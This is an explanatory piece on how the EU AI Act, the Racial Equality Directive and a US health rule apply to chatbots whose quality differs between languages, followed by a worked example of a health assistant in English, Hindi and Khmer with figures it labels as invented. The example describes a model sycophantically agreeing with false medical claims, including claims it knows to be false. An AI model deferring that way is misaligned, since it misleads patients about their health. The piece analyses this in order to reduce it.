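The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets no limit on how much a system's quality may differ between languages. Its strictest relevant duties apply to providers of "high-risk" systems, who must use data that represents the people the system is meant for, consider the setting where those people will use it, and look for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination. Where appropriate, the instructions for use must also state how well the system works for particular groups. A provider that knows its high-risk system often endorses false claims in Khmer would struggle to justify omitting that from the instructions.

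Many chatbots are not high-risk under the EU AI Act. An assistant that gives general tips on sleep and diet usually isn't. Software intended to help diagnose or treat patients counts as a medical device under separate EU law, and the Act as adopted classes it as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, so a provider needs to check which dates now apply.

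The Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and it bans exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The first ban probably doesn't cover ordinary sycophancy, and the second doesn't list language as a source of vulnerability.

Developers of general-purpose models must document them for regulators and for companies that build on them. The voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. For the most advanced models, it asks developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer could examine severe sycophancy as part of assessing harmful manipulation, but the code doesn't require developers to compare agreement rates between languages.

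Anti-discrimination law may reach further. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language, but it mainly binds EU institutions and governments applying EU law. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 also covers private companies, in areas including healthcare, education and services offered to the public. It protects ethnic origin and doesn't mention language. However, its rule on indirect discrimination prohibits practices that look neutral but put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, even unintentionally, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

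A gap in Khmer fits this rule better than a gap in English or Spanish, because most Khmer speakers in Europe share an ethnic origin. But the EU's Court of Justice held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that country of birth alone doesn't establish ethnic origin, which depends on several factors. A court might treat language the same way. It would also have to decide whether the difficulty of training a model in a small language justifies the disadvantage, so the outcome is hard to predict.

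American rules come closer to regulating the technology itself. A federal rule issued in 2024 requires health providers that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator check machine translations of critical text. It's unclear whether the rule would cover a chatbot that composes its advice in Khmer, since that may not count as translation.

### A health assistant in English, Hindi and Khmer

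Suppose a group of clinics in France plans to offer patients a health assistant in English, Hindi and Khmer. Before release, the assistant's developer tests it in each language with 300 questions that contain false claims, such as that antibiotics cure flu, and a neutral version of each question. All the figures are invented.

| | English | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer when asked neutrally | 276 (92%) | 264 (88%) | 165 (55%) |
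| Knows it but agrees with the false claim | 22 of 276 (8%) | 79 of 264 (30%) | 33 of 165 (20%) |
| Doesn't know it and agrees | 12 of 24 (50%) | 18 of 36 (50%) | 95 of 135 (70%) |
| Unwarranted agreement rate | 34 of 300 (11%) | 97 of 300 (32%) | 128 of 300 (43%) |

Hindi and Khmer both have high rates of wrong agreement, but for different reasons. In Hindi, 79 of the 97 wrong agreements concern facts the model knows, while in Khmer, 95 of the 128 concern facts it doesn't know.

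The developer first instructs the model to reason before answering. If this halves the agreement on known facts and changes nothing else, the rate falls from 32% to 19% in Hindi, but only from 43% to 37% in Khmer. The Hindi rate is still well above the English rate of 11%, so the next step is preference training with Hindi examples, which should include some where the user is right. The developer also has to check that the reasoning, if it happens in English, doesn't worsen advice on fasting or home remedies.

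The developer then runs the same-belief test on the corrections in English and Hindi. If Hindi readers miss a correction because the model words it too gently, the developer makes the verdict plainer and keeps the respectful form of address. This change takes little work, and more medical training data would not replace it.

The clinics shouldn't release open-ended medical advice in Khmer yet. The assistant can help people book appointments, show pages that Khmer-speaking clinicians have approved, and pass medical questions to a nurse with an interpreter. It should tell users in Khmer about this limit. Dropping Khmer altogether would bring the unwarranted agreement rate to zero, but it would leave Khmer-speaking patients with less help than the others and might be hard to justify under the directive on ethnic origin.

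Meanwhile the developer can commission Khmer medical text and look for a model with a more suitable tokenizer. Suppose this work raises the model's knowledge in Khmer to 88%, as in Hindi, and the rates in the table's second and third rows don't change. The unwarranted agreement rate would fall to 26%, still more than twice the English rate. About two thirds of the wrong agreements would then concern facts the model knows, so Khmer would need the same training against deference as Hindi.
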